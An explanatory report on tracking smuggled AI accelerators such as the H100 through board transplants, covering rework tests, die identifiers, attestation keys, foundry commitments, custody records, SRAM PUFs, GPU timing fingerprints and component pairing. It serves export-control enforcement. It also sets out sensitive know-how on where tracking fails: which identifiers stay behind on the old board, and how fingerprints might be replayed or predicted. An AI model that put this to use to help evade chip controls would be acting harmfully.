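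The inspector could give the 67 flagged modules a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, it would flag about 16 of the reworked modules and two or three of the others, so about 87% of the modules flagged twice would be reworked. But the two tests together would miss about four reworked modules instead of two. Two tests for similar marks would probably share some errors, so a visual examination followed by an X-ray should work better than two visual examinations.

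Testing modules that already look suspicious also raises the share of alarms that are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 were reworked, the original test would produce 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% would be correct. AS6171 similarly applies to parts with an unknown history or a risky source. For AI chips, an inspector might start with modules whose serial numbers don't match the paperwork.

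### Lawful repair

Even a correct alarm shows only that somebody reworked the module. Repair shops replace faulty parts, refurbishers move working processors to new boards, and electronics factories resolder connections that fail inspection. This work can leave the same signs as an illicit transplant because it involves the same heating and soldering.

If 15 of the 20 reworked modules had ordinary repairs and five had illicit transplants, the test will catch four or five of the illicit ones. The inspector still has 67 alarms to investigate, and only about 7% of them will lead to an illicit transplant. Most of the other alarms come from modules that were never reworked, and the rest come from ordinary repairs.

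Repair records could clear many of these owners. If a repairer reported moving a processor from one registered board to another, the inspector would expect to find rework on the second board. Rework with no matching record would deserve more attention. This depends on repairers keeping honest records and on regulators not treating every reported repair as evidence of wrongdoing. If regulators did, owners might avoid reporting repairs, much as defence contractors avoided reporting suspect parts.

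Records would also have to supply most of the information that laboratory tests can't provide. If the transplanted H100 reached a laboratory abroad, an X-ray might show unusual solder under the package, and an ageing test might suggest several months of heavy use. But another H100 that had been transplanted and used in the same way at a different company could produce the same results. Occasionally an old marking under a new one would show a production lot or date, but a lot contains many chips.

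Ageing tests are particularly poor at identifying an individual chip because they are designed to cancel out the manufacturing variation that makes each die different. They can show that a processor has been used before, but rarely which processor it is or who held it.

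## Does an identifier or key inside the silicon survive a move to a new board?

A die identifier or device key survives a board transplant because it moves with the die. It can also distinguish one H100 from another, which laboratory tests can rarely do.

Even if an identifier survives the move, an inspector may not be able to read it, a remote reply might come from the wrong die, and the identifier or reply may not lead to the last lawful owner.

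### How a die stores its number

Unlike ordinary memory, which software can rewrite, a one-time-programmable fuse changes only once. In the type that nacicankaya describes, the factory permanently breaks a tiny metal link. An intact link can stand for 0 and a broken one for 1, so a row of fuses can hold a number.

Suppose the H100's die came from column 5, row 9 of wafer 17 in its production lot. As five-digit binary numbers, these are 00101, 01001 and 10001. The tester would record them in 15 fuses by breaking six, one for each 1, and would use more fuses to record the lot. Real formats differ, but the principle is the same. No other die has the same combination of lot, wafer and position.

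A die identifier can hold more than a position. *Sidense and Intellitech collaborate on electronic chip IDs* (Law, 2017) describes a commercial design with fields for the vendor, factory, speed and temperature grades, and whether the die passed its tests. An optional field holds a hash, a short value calculated from all the other data. If somebody changed one bit of the identifier, the hash would no longer match. But anyone can calculate a hash, so a matching one doesn't prove who wrote the data.

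The 2013 edition of IEEE 1149.1, the test standard that gave the die identifier its own register, also defines a way to read it. A reader sends an instruction one bit at a time through the chip's test port, which has four or five pins. The instruction selects the identifier's register, and the chip sends the contents back the same way. The inspector needs access to the port's pins on the board but doesn't have to open the package. IEEE revises its active standards every ten years, so this one is due to change, and Siemens' *JTAG family update* describes the work on a new edition.

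A chip can contain an identifier that outsiders cannot read. In the design Law describes, the chip's designer chooses which data stay readable through the port after testing and which the factory locks. Intellitech, which developed the design with Sidense, offered the public a free program for reading die identifiers, but it would not be able to read locked ones.

### What NVIDIA documents about its own identifiers

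NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for the software library that monitoring programs use to query its GPUs, describes the serial number as the board's, as does the nvidia-smi manual. NVIDIA states that the board's part number is stored in the infoROM, a small memory on the board. It doesn't say outright that the serial number is stored there too, but this is almost certainly the case, because software can read a serial number only on products with an infoROM.

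It is harder to tell whether the UUID belongs to the processor or the board, because NVIDIA doesn't say here where it is stored either. NVIDIA calls it immutable, which suggests that ordinary users can't edit it, but it could still belong to the board. NVIDIA or an authorised repairer could find out by reading the UUID before and after a repair that moves a processor to another board.

| Identifier | What is known | Where it is | After a transplant |
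|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Matches the tag on the board | Board, almost certainly in the infoROM | Stays with the old board |
| UUID | Unique, immutable and not printed on the board | Not stated | Unknown |
| Per-device identifier | Software can read it on newer GPUs | Not stated | Unknown |
| Device key | Every H100 has its own | Die | Moves with the processor |
| Device certificate | Software can retrieve it | Not stated | Still matches the key |
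| Die identifier | NVIDIA's library has no function for reading it | Die, if the H100 has one | Moves with the processor |

The evidence for the device key's location is NVIDIA's statement that the H100's secure mode depends on a root of trust on the die (the circuitry that all the other security checks rely on) and Edgeless Systems' statement that the private key is in fuses. The certificate's location matters less because it is a public file in which NVIDIA vouches for the matching public key. Even if the hardware's only copy stayed with the old board, a registry that had saved its own copy could still check the processor's signature.

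NVIDIA doesn't document whether an outside inspector can read an H100's die identifier through software or a test port. Inspectors can't count on test-port access, because manufacturers generally close off their test circuits before sale. Public specifications were also lacking for the H100's security features, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how they work from scattered sources.

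A key with an NVIDIA certificate doesn't always belong to a processor. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, the identity key in the switch system that connects GB200 processors may be in the component itself, an external root of trust, or a separate security chip. A registry that recorded a key from a separate chip would track that chip, and probably its board.

It's easy to make similar mistakes with serial numbers. The sample output in NVIDIA's guide to finding them shows the same serial number for a baseboard and a GPU module, though NVIDIA may have reused an example.

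### How a key proves more than a number

A decoy can repeat a die identifier, but it can't copy a device key from the chip's replies, because the chip signs with the key without revealing it.

With an H100, the exchange works roughly as follows:

1. The checker picks a long random number that it has never used before and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the number in a report, together with measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the report.
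3. The checker confirms that the report contains the number it just sent, and uses the public key to verify the signature.
4. The checker follows the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and makes sure that none has expired or been revoked.

In symbols, where n is the random number and m the measurements:

signature = Sign(private key, n and m)

Verify(public key, n and m, signature) = true or false

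Suppose yesterday's random number was 4817 and today's is 9063. A recording of yesterday's report contains 4817, so it fails the third step. If somebody changes the number in the recording to 9063, the signature no longer matches the report. Only a device with the private key can produce a valid answer to today's challenge. (Real random numbers are far longer, so that a repeat is practically impossible.)

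NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists each check's result separately, which is useful after a transplant. One check compares the firmware measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If the H100's new card supplied unfamiliar firmware, the GPU might fail that check even though its signature was valid. A registry that kept only the overall result would record a failure, and its operators might not notice that the signature had identified the missing processor.

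The results also include a "Universal Entity Id", and one older version includes the GPU's UUID. A monitoring tool could therefore record which GPU it had checked, as well as whether that GPU was genuine. NVIDIA doesn't explain in the list how it derives the entity ID, so a registry would be safer storing each GPU's certificate.

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the reply, but it doesn't show which board the processor is on or, without a timing check, where the processor is. It also doesn't cover the other dies in the package. Memory harvested from an H100 would carry no trace of the processor's key.

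The binding also lasts only as long as the key stays secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for strong protection against physical attacks, which could expose keys. NVIDIA's confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

Infineon, a German chipmaker, already uses factory-installed keys to prove where its chips come from. Erik Wood, who works on product security there, told Semiconductor Engineering in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the company had first considered programming chips in isolated secure rooms, which would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. With a key, customers can confirm that a chip came from Infineon without seeing its paper trail. But this kind of proof identifies the manufacturer, which a regulator looking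 for a smuggled H100 already knows is NVIDIA.

### Protecting the factory's list

Inspectors who read a die identifier need a reliable record to check it against. Nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its production record, a short value that would make any later change detectable without disclosing the record.

An insider might help smugglers by deleting or altering database entries. TSMC has already had to deal with suspected insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets about a new manufacturing process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on screens, which doesn't require permission to edit a database.

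The commitment would use a hash tree (Merkle tree). TSMC would hash each chip's entry, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until one value, the root, remained. It would publish only the root.

A toy version with four chips shows how this works. Give each chip's entry a two-digit hash, and combine two hashes with this rule:

combined hash = last two digits of (7 × left hash + 3 × right hash)

Now suppose an insider changes the entry for chip 3 after TSMC has published the root:

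| | Original record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Chip 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Chip 3 | 63 | **20** |
| Chip 4 | 81 | 81 |
| Chips 1 and 2 combined | 19 | 19 |
| Chips 3 and 4 combined | 84 | **83** |
| Root | 85 | **82** |

An auditor who recalculates the tree gets 82, but TSMC published 85, so somebody must have changed the record. With this simple rule, an insider could easily find other entries that also give 85, but real hash functions make that practically impossible.

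TSMC could also prove that one chip was on the list without disclosing the rest. For chip 3, it would reveal that chip's entry, the hash of chip 4 (81), and the combined hash of chips 1 and 2 (19). An inspector could then calculate 84 and 85 and compare the result with the published root. For a list of a million chips, TSMC would need to reveal only about 20 hashes along with the entry, because each level of the tree halves the number of values. TSMC should add a secret random value to every entry before hashing it. Wafer positions follow a pattern, so an outsider might otherwise guess an entry and check the guess against its hash.

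Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging website certificates, is a good precedent. It uses the same kind of tree and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. Nacicankaya suggests publishing a new root with each batch of chips and keeping the batch's size secret, which would address some of TSMC's likely confidentiality objections.

A commitment can't correct a list that was wrong from the start. If TSMC left out some chips before publishing the root, the calculation would still work. Nacicankaya considers this scenario contrived for chips made before governments had much reason to hide them. That is reasonable for older chips, but less so for future ones, which a government might want to keep off the list from the beginning.

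The standard documents how a die identifier works, but nacicankaya only infers that TSMC writes one on every AI chip and still has the records from the last few years. The post's title says TSMC "most definitely" has such a record, but the text's "in all likelihood" fits the evidence better.

Even a complete list of dies could overcount working processors. Factories write the identifier before packaging, so the list could include dies that failed their tests or were discarded later. To count usable AI chips, inspectors would also need test results and packaging records.

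### Who held the chip last

The foundry's record can show that a chip exists, but showing who last held it requires custody records. *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020) proposes that companies sign for a chip as it moves through the supply chain. In a simplified version for the H100, NVIDIA would sign a statement that it had sold the chip to a server maker, and the server maker would add a signed statement that it had sold the chip to the cloud company. Anyone with the companies' public keys could check both signatures.

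If inspectors later found the H100 abroad and its record had no further entries, they would know to question the cloud company. They could not tell from the record whether the company was a smuggler, a victim of theft, or an honest seller whose buyer never signed.

In Nacicankaya's description of this scheme, companies sign the die identifier. But Zhang's *Robust Solutions for Enabling Trust in Digital Circuits* (2022) describes a small radio tag on the package, which distributors can check with a commercial reader. The tag needs no battery, so a distributor doesn't have to power up the chip or own test equipment. It would move with the package in a transplant, but it is separate from the die, so its link to the die depends on how firmly it is attached. The cooler on an AI processor might also block the radio signal.

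In the last step of Zhang's scheme, the final buyer tests for earlier use by measuring the chip's frequency and comparing it with the value the manufacturer recorded when the chip was new. A mismatch suggests that the chip is recycled. For an H100 openly sold as used, a mismatch would be expected, so the signatures would be more useful.

Signed records also need protection against false transfers. *Blockchain-based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain*, by Dixon, Cui and Guin, describes a system in which ownership changes only when both a transfer and a confirmation are on record. This would stop the cloud company from assigning its missing H100 to a firm that had never received it, unless both parties were dishonest. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the Southeast Asian company standing in for Chinese buyers could have confirmed every delivery. Investigators could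 still have used the record to identify which company to ask for the servers.

The same framework doesn't register chips from brokers outside its membership. This protects honest members from chips with a doubtful history, but it also ends a smuggled processor's record at the last member to hold it.

### Work on a common record

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, is trying to connect the records companies already keep. Its April 2025 workshop identified traceability as the industry's top priority, and a second workshop in January 2026 brought chipmakers together with their customers. The speakers listed for NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* came from AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft and several carmakers, among others, but not from NVIDIA or TSMC.

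Large buyers have their own reasons to want such records. In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), the Google and Microsoft speakers argued that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone. The records that solve this problem for honest buyers could also help a regulator.

*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that companies at the January workshop were willing to agree on common standards and terms. Few wanted to replace their internal systems, and many were reluctant to share data that gave them a competitive advantage. They also disagreed about who should pay. Packages that combine dies from several suppliers made the problem more urgent, because a buyer has to trust every supplier.

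The cloud and chip companies aimed to agree within six months on the minimum information a traceability record should contain. They would then test it and estimate the cost. In May 2026, Lightman and colleagues said that NIST would start work on a prototype within a couple of months and would probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. They had not yet decided whether the prototype would cover the whole supply chain or only part.

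A partial version could lack one of the links between die, package, card and buyer, and inspectors would then be unable to trace the transplanted H100 to the cloud company.

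## Can a chip be recognised by its own manufacturing variation?

Manufacturing variation could identify a processor even if the registry had no die identifier for it and somebody had extracted its device key. The variation is part of the silicon, so it stays with the die when the die is moved to another board. But this only works if somebody measured the chip before it went missing and the measurement comes out the same on the new board.

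### Reading a pattern from memory

The best-studied method uses the start-up values of static memory (SRAM), which some ageing tests also read. Most cells start with the same value each time the chip powers on, so the cells form a pattern that barely changes between starts but differs from chip to chip. Engineers use this pattern as a physical unclonable function (PUF).

At enrolment, the manufacturer records the pattern. A checker can read it again later and compare the two. They seldom match exactly, because some cells are so evenly balanced that electrical noise decides how they start. The usual measure of the difference is:

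distance = number of differing bits ÷ total number of bits

The within-chip distance is how much two readings of the same chip differ, and the between-chip distance is how much readings of two different chips differ. A PUF works only if the within-chip distance is much smaller than the between-chip distance.

Suppose a registry holds 16-bit patterns for two H100s, and an inspector reads an unlabelled one:

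| | Pattern | Bits that differ from the new reading | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reading | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | | |
| Record for H100 A | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 1 | 6% |
| Record for H100 B | 0010 1011 0110 1100 | 8 | 50% |

The processor is probably A, with one changed bit. Its distance from B is typical of unrelated chips, because two random bits agree half the time.

Sixteen bits would be too few for a large registry. Seventeen of the 65,536 possible patterns are within one bit of A's record, so about one unrelated chip in 3,900 would also match it. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of bits.

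### Turning a noisy pattern into a key

A chip can also use its start-up pattern to rebuild a secret key, but the key must be identical every time. At enrolment, the chip therefore calculates helper data that lets it correct changed bits later without revealing the key.

In a toy version, the key is a single bit, 1, and five memory cells start as 10110. The chip repeats the key bit five times (11111) and marks each place where this differs from the cells' pattern. The result, 01001, is the helper data. Later, one cell changes and the pattern becomes 10010. The chip flips the bits that the helper data marks and gets 11011. Most of these are 1s, so the key bit is 1.

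This would still work if two cells changed, but not if three did. Someone who saw only the helper data could not tell whether the key bit was 1 with pattern 10110 or 0 with pattern 01001.

Whether a chip can rebuild its key after a transplant can depend on where its helper data is stored. *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024), an article from Synopsys, which sells the technology, lists memory inside the chip, separate memory on the board, and cloud storage as options. If an AI processor's helper data were on its board, a transplant would leave the data behind. The processor would still have its start-up pattern but could not rebuild its old key. A registry could prevent this by keeping a copy of the helper data, since it isn't secret.

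The H100 reportedly stores its key in fuses, so this problem would apply only to a future AI chip that used a PUF instead.

### Heat and age

Temperature changes the pattern considerably. *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives* (Schrijen and van der Leest, 2012) compared seven types of memory at −40, 20 and 80 °C. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 boards carrying two closely related microcontrollers. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (Wang, Selimis and colleagues, 2020) studied the effect of age by switching 16 small computer boards on and off for two years at room temperature and taking about 175 million readings.

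| Study | Average within-chip distance at the start or near enrolment temperature | Average within-chip distance later or at other temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Schrijen and van der Leest | 2.8% to 4.8%, depending on the memory | 6.0% to 14.8% at −40 °C; 6.5% to 10.5% at 80 °C |
| Zeinzinger and colleagues | 3.9% and 4.2% for the two models | 5.4% and 7.7% at 50 °C |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 3.0% after two years |

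These distances are all far below the distances between different chips, which averaged between 45% and 50% in the 2012 tests and about 47% in the two-year test. The worst reading in 2012 differed from its chip's enrolment record by 20.5%. Different chips of that memory type differed by 45.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so even the worst reading was much closer to its own chip's record than to another chip's typical record.

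Schrijen, van der Leest and Wang's team all worked for Intrinsic-ID, which develops SRAM PUFs, so they had a stake in the results. But Zeinzinger and colleagues, at an Austrian university and a research centre, found similar levels of noise.

They also found that the difference from the enrolment temperature mattered more than the temperature itself. When they allowed for five wrong bits in a 128-bit pattern, their error correction worked at 25 °C, the temperature at which they had enrolled the chips, but failed at 10 and 50 °C. Allowing for eight wrong bits fixed this but increased the helper data from 81 to 1,600 kibibytes. A scheme that enrolled AI processors in a cool factory would need enough tolerance to recognise them in a hot server.

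Manufacturers can reduce the noise by using only the most stable cells. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), this kept the share of changed bits to 1% at 25 °C, 1.33% between 40 and 80 °C, and 1.67% after five hours of continuous running.

Ageing seems to be a smaller problem than heat. The wear that can reveal a recycled part adds only a little noise when the aim is to recognise a particular chip. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs*, ageing equivalent to about 22 days of normal use changed only around 1% of the bits. Wang and colleagues found that tests with artificial heat and voltage had overestimated the damage. However, their boards were under less stress than an AI processor, which may run hot for years.

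Most of these figures come from chips with much older designs than the H100. A vendor's article, Design & Reuse's *SRAM PUF*, reports that newer manufacturing processes, down to 7 nanometres, often produce fewer changed bits. This is encouraging, but the H100 uses an even newer process.

### The missing solder test

None of these experiments removed a chip from its board and measured it again. Bijnens and van der Leest list temperature, voltage, humidity and electromagnetic interference, but not soldering, among the conditions in which engineers have tested SRAM PUFs. Their temperature range ends at 150 °C, below the roughly 217 °C at which common lead-free solder melts.

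No one appears to have published measurements of an SRAM start-up pattern or a GPU fingerprint before and after desoldering or reballing. Such measurements are the evidence that a tracking scheme based on manufacturing variation needs most.

The closest soldering result is for resistive memory, which stores data as high or low electrical resistance. *Demonstration of SMT-reflow Immune and SCA-resilient PUF on 28nm RRAM device array* (2023) reports that a PUF made from this memory withstood the heat of soldering. Its abstract gives a tolerance of up to 200 °C and describes the work as one of the first such demonstrations for any PUF. But the result is only weak evidence about SRAM, because resistive memory keeps a programmed state without power, while an SRAM pattern forms again each time the chip powers on.

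An SRAM pattern would probably still survive a transplant, though this is only an inference for now. The pattern comes from physical differences between transistors that date from manufacture, and soldering would have to alter a large share of the cells before the chip could be mistaken for a different one. If a transplant changed 10% of the bits on top of the usual noise, a checker could still recognise the chip easily, but a system that derives a key from the pattern might fail if it tolerates too few errors.

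The new board's power supply could also affect the reading. Schrijen and van der Leest raised and lowered the supply voltage by 10% and saw almost no effect, which they had expected because the pattern forms while the voltage is still rising. However, experiments have found that start-up values depend strongly on how quickly the voltage rises, according to *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026), a survey of PUFs. A replacement board with a different power circuit might therefore add noise even if it supplied the right voltage.

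The survey also notes that a start-up pattern is unavailable once the chip is running. A regulator would have to restart a busy GPU to get one, and the chipmaker would have to provide access to the memory before other software overwrote it.

### Fingerprinting a GPU with software

Software can avoid these difficulties by timing a GPU as it runs. A GPU contains many small processing units that work in parallel, and manufacturing variation makes some of them slightly faster than others.

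*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that even a web page can measure this variation. Their program gave selected units of the graphics chip a slow drawing task and timed the result. They tested 88 computers and phones in nine groups with the same or closely related hardware, and used software to work out which device in a group had produced each reading. With the best settings, the software was right 95.8% of the time for ten computers with NVIDIA GTX 1650 cards (guessing would score 10%), but only 64% of the time for 23 computers with an older Intel chip (guessing, 4%) and 37% for six Samsung phones (guessing, 17%).

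In the closest published experiment to a transplant test, researchers swapped the processors, which had built-in graphics, between two computers of the same model. The software's results followed the processors, although everything else stayed in place. This is good evidence that the signal came from the chip and not the rest of the computer. But the test covered only one pair of processors, and they sat in sockets, so the swap involved no heating or desoldering.

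*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a fingerprint, based on tiny rounding differences in calculations, that identifies a GPU's model but not the individual unit. This could expose an older processor with a newer one's markings, but it could not distinguish the transplanted H100 from any other H100.

### Twenty-four H200s

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for AI chips. It proposes a timed location check intended to work even if somebody has extracted a GPU's device key. The GPU returns a fingerprint instead of a signature, and the server compares that fingerprint with one recorded before the chip was sold.

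One fingerprinting program makes a GPU's processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each unit reads shows its place in the order, which varies from one GPU to another. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results into a fingerprint.

An attacker could easily record a fixed fingerprint and send it again, so the server also supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same GPU. The registry has to collect fingerprints for many seeds in advance and keep them secret, then use each seed only once.

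Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs from a cloud marketplace and ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs as fingerprints and used the other two to test recognition. The software measured the distance from each test fingerprint to every registered one with the same seed and chose the GPU with the closest match.

| Method | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
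|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match from two test runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing among the 24 GPUs would have been right about 4% of the time, so the GPUs differ in ways that software can measure. The method compared the fingerprints without machine learning. But every test GPU was already registered, and the software always matched it to one of those 24. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether the software would reject an unregistered GPU.

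Tee and Happel say they have not established whether the fingerprints stay stable after transport, a power cycle or a change of temperature. A transplanted processor would normally go through all three, as well as soldering.

The program's slowness also makes location checks harder. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty would be about 2,900 kilometres (100 for each millisecond), which is more than the distance from Singapore to Sanya. A chip can answer much faster by signing a short message with a device key.

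The scheme also fails if somebody can produce the right fingerprint quickly without the registered GPU. Tee and Happel also leave open whether this is possible, and earlier work on PUFs gives some reason for caution. Making a second chip with the same random variations is impractical, but an attacker only has to reproduce the chip's answers, and researchers have trained software models to predict the responses of some PUF designs. *PUFs*, an evaluation of several designs on real chips, found that an attacker could guess some responses of a PUF based on ring oscillators with high probability. Bijnens and van der Leest say that security laboratories have found no weakness in Synopsys' SRAM PUF, but this is the seller's account, and it doesn't apply to a GPU race that nobody designed as a security feature.

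### A stable map of two different GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers a customer who rents a GPU and wants to know whether the provider has swapped it. The customer runs a program that measures how many clock cycles each processing unit needs to fetch data from different parts of memory, which produces a map of delays, or latencies, across the chip.

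An RTX 5090 gaming card ran at full load for six hours, with the delays of its processing units mapped every minute. The map hardly changed. Each unit's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every map had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the first. The card's temperature was typically about 62 °C, so the test shows that the map is stable under steady heavy use, but not whether it would stay the same after a move to a different cooler.

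The test of whether the maps could identify a GPU compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. Together the two cards have 358 processing units. The software adjusted each unit's delays so that overall speed didn't matter, then found the most similar unit among the other 357. That unit was on the same card every time, which gives the reported accuracy of 100%.

But the two cards are different products, with 170 and 188 active processing units and caches of different sizes. A registry of H100s needs to distinguish chips of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the result doesn't show the method could distinguish two RTX 5090s.

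The method may still help identify a GPU's model. Its maps showed that a V100, an older NVIDIA processor, had one unified memory area, while an H200 had two and a B200 consisted of two joined dies. A seller who put B200 markings on an older processor would have trouble reproducing the two-die pattern.

Alpay and Alpay also combined the map with a location check. Using 168 internet measurement points, they placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. They argue that the fingerprint prevents a provider from answering the location check with a substitute machine. In their experiment, however, the measurement points timed replies from the host computer's network port, while the GPU measured its map separately. The timing therefore doesn't show that the map was measured at that location.

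In a companion study, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) made similar maps of two data-centre cards of the same model, the L40. The cards' average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns of delay across their processing units had a correlation of only 0.63. Software distinguished the two cards without error.

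Some of that difference may come from which parts of the chip are switched off. An L40 uses 142 of the die's 144 processing units. There are only 10,296 ways to choose the two inactive ones, so this feature alone could not separate 100,000 cards. The cards also ran different driver software on different computers. Laor and colleagues swapped hardware between computers to rule out an effect from the rest of the system, but this study did not.

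### From 24 chips to 100,000

A registry has to avoid confusing any two of its chips, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of chips. With n chips, there are:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Tee and Happel saw no confusion among their 24 GPUs, which make 276 pairs. A registry of 100,000 GPUs would contain about 5 billion pairs. After n trials without a failure, a rule of thumb is that the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so the true rate of confusion could still be around 1%. At that rate, each GPU in the registry would have about 1,000 lookalikes. The real rate may be far lower, but 24 GPUs are too few to establish that, especially since the pairs overlap and aren't independent trials.

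Even a rate that sounds very low can cause trouble. Suppose a fingerprint wrongly matches one unrelated record in 10,000. This rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for AI processors. Its effect depends on how many records the inspector has to search:

| What the inspector does | Records compared | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether a GPU is the one its owner named | 1 | 0.0001 |
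| Searches a list of 500 missing GPUs | 500 | 0.05 |
| Searches the whole registry | 100,000 | 10 |

The first task is checking a claimed identity. If a cloud company says that a certain H100 is still in its rack, the inspector compares the fingerprint of the chip in the rack with that H100's record. A substitute would have a one in 10,000 chance of passing, which is low enough for most purposes.

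Identifying an unknown processor found abroad is much harder, because it must be compared with every record in the registry. The search would return about ten wrong matches, plus the right one if the registry contained it, and ten innocent companies might have to explain where their processors were. Reducing this to an average of one wrong match per hundred full searches would require a false-match rate of one in 10 million.

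Measuring the same GPU again would reduce random noise, but it would not separate two GPUs that behave alike. Evidence that narrows the list of candidates would help more. If inspectors could read a die identifier, they would need only one comparison to confirm it. Knowing the production lot or checking a list of reported thefts could also shorten the search.

SRAM patterns should work much better for identifying large numbers of chips. Bijnens and van der Leest say that a few dozen bytes are enough to identify every chip in the world uniquely, and the wide gap between within-chip and between-chip distances makes this plausible. There is no comparable body of measurements for GPU timing.

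All of these methods also require a record made before the chip went missing. Manufacturers could fingerprint future processors at the factory. For the H100s already in use, a registry would need owners to run the program voluntarily, and the cloud company in the opening example would have had to run it before somebody took its processor.

### What a new board might change

It is not known whether a timing-based fingerprint would survive a board transplant, but there are reasons to expect that much of it would. The processing units, the cache and the connections between them are all on the die, so they move together. Alpay and Başaran count delays in clock cycles, which should cancel out some of the effect of changes in clock speed. In the swap by Laor and colleagues, each processor moved to a different board, though one of the same model.

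A different board could still disturb the measurement. Its power circuit may hold the voltage less steadily, and its cooler may keep some parts of the die warmer than before. Either could change the chip's speed and the order in which its processing units finish a race. Tee and Happel's fingerprint depends on that order, so it may be more sensitive to these changes than a map of average delays is. The new board's firmware may also use different clock and power settings.

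Alpay and Başaran trained software to identify which of an L40's processing units had produced a given set of delays. Software trained while the card was idle was right only 8.5% of the time when the card was under load, even though the card hadn't been moved. Retraining under load raised the accuracy to 91.4%. The card's overall map hardly changed, so this doesn't mean that the GPU had become unrecognisable. But it suggests that a registry should record each GPU under several conditions, and that the finest details of a fingerprint may be the least likely to survive a move.

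A rebuilt gaming card may have different memory chips, so a fingerprint based on memory access times would partly reflect the replacements. A fingerprint based only on the cache on the processor die should be less affected. Memory replacement would matter less on an H100, whose memory normally moves with the processor.

Repair companies could help answer this question during lawful work. They could fingerprint a working processor before and after moving it to a replacement board, then compare the change with that in similar processors that had only been switched off and shipped. Thirty successful matches without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 matches.

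## Can a chip be tied to its board or enclosure so that removal shows?

A fingerprint can show that a processor is already in the registry, but not that somebody has moved it to another board. Manufacturers could design the hardware so that the move leaves evidence. With pairing, components check each other's identity. Tamper-evident parts and enclosures change when somebody disturbs them. Board-level measurement compares the electrical behaviour of an assembled board with an earlier reading.

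The consequences of a transplant would differ:

| Design | What a transplant leaves behind | Who learns of it | Does the processor still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing that warns | A recorded mismatch | The owner, and the manufacturer if the device contacts it | Yes |
| Pairing that blocks | The same mismatch | Whoever tries to start the device | No, or only partly |
| Tamper-evident seal or tag | A broken or altered seal | An inspector who examines it | Yes |
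| Enclosure that responds | Erased keys | Anyone expecting a signed message from the chip | Not necessarily |
| Board-level measurement | A reading that no longer matches | An inspector, or software on the device | Depends on the software |

### Parts that check each other

O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing as a defence against the kind of conversion that put gaming processors on server boards. Components would compare identifiers and would not work in an unapproved combination. A version for a future AI processor might run like this:

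1. The factory stores the public key of a security chip on the card in permanent memory on the processor die.
2. Whenever the processor starts, it challenges the security chip and checks the signed reply.
3. If the check fails, the firmware logs the mismatch, adds it to the next attestation report, or halts.

If the H100 in the opening case had worked this way, it would have failed the check on its new card, because the part it was paired with was still in the drawer. The stored key has to be in the processor's package, since a record kept on the board would stay behind when the processor was moved.

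Rebuilt RTX 4090s run on boards that NVIDIA didn't make, so any pairing between those processors and their original boards evidently doesn't prevent a transplant. It is unclear whether an H100 would work properly on a new board.

*SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, concludes that designers should start with cryptographic checks between components and use tamper detection to fill the gaps. It covers more than fifty real and proposed attacks on circuit boards, and finds that proper design and careful implementation could prevent most of them. Many of the affected products had no serious protection of this kind, although suitable components are now on sale. But the review mostly concerns attackers who want to steal secrets or take control of a device. A smuggler may only want the processor to run, so a check that protects data without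 blocking operation might not matter to them.

### What happened with iPhones

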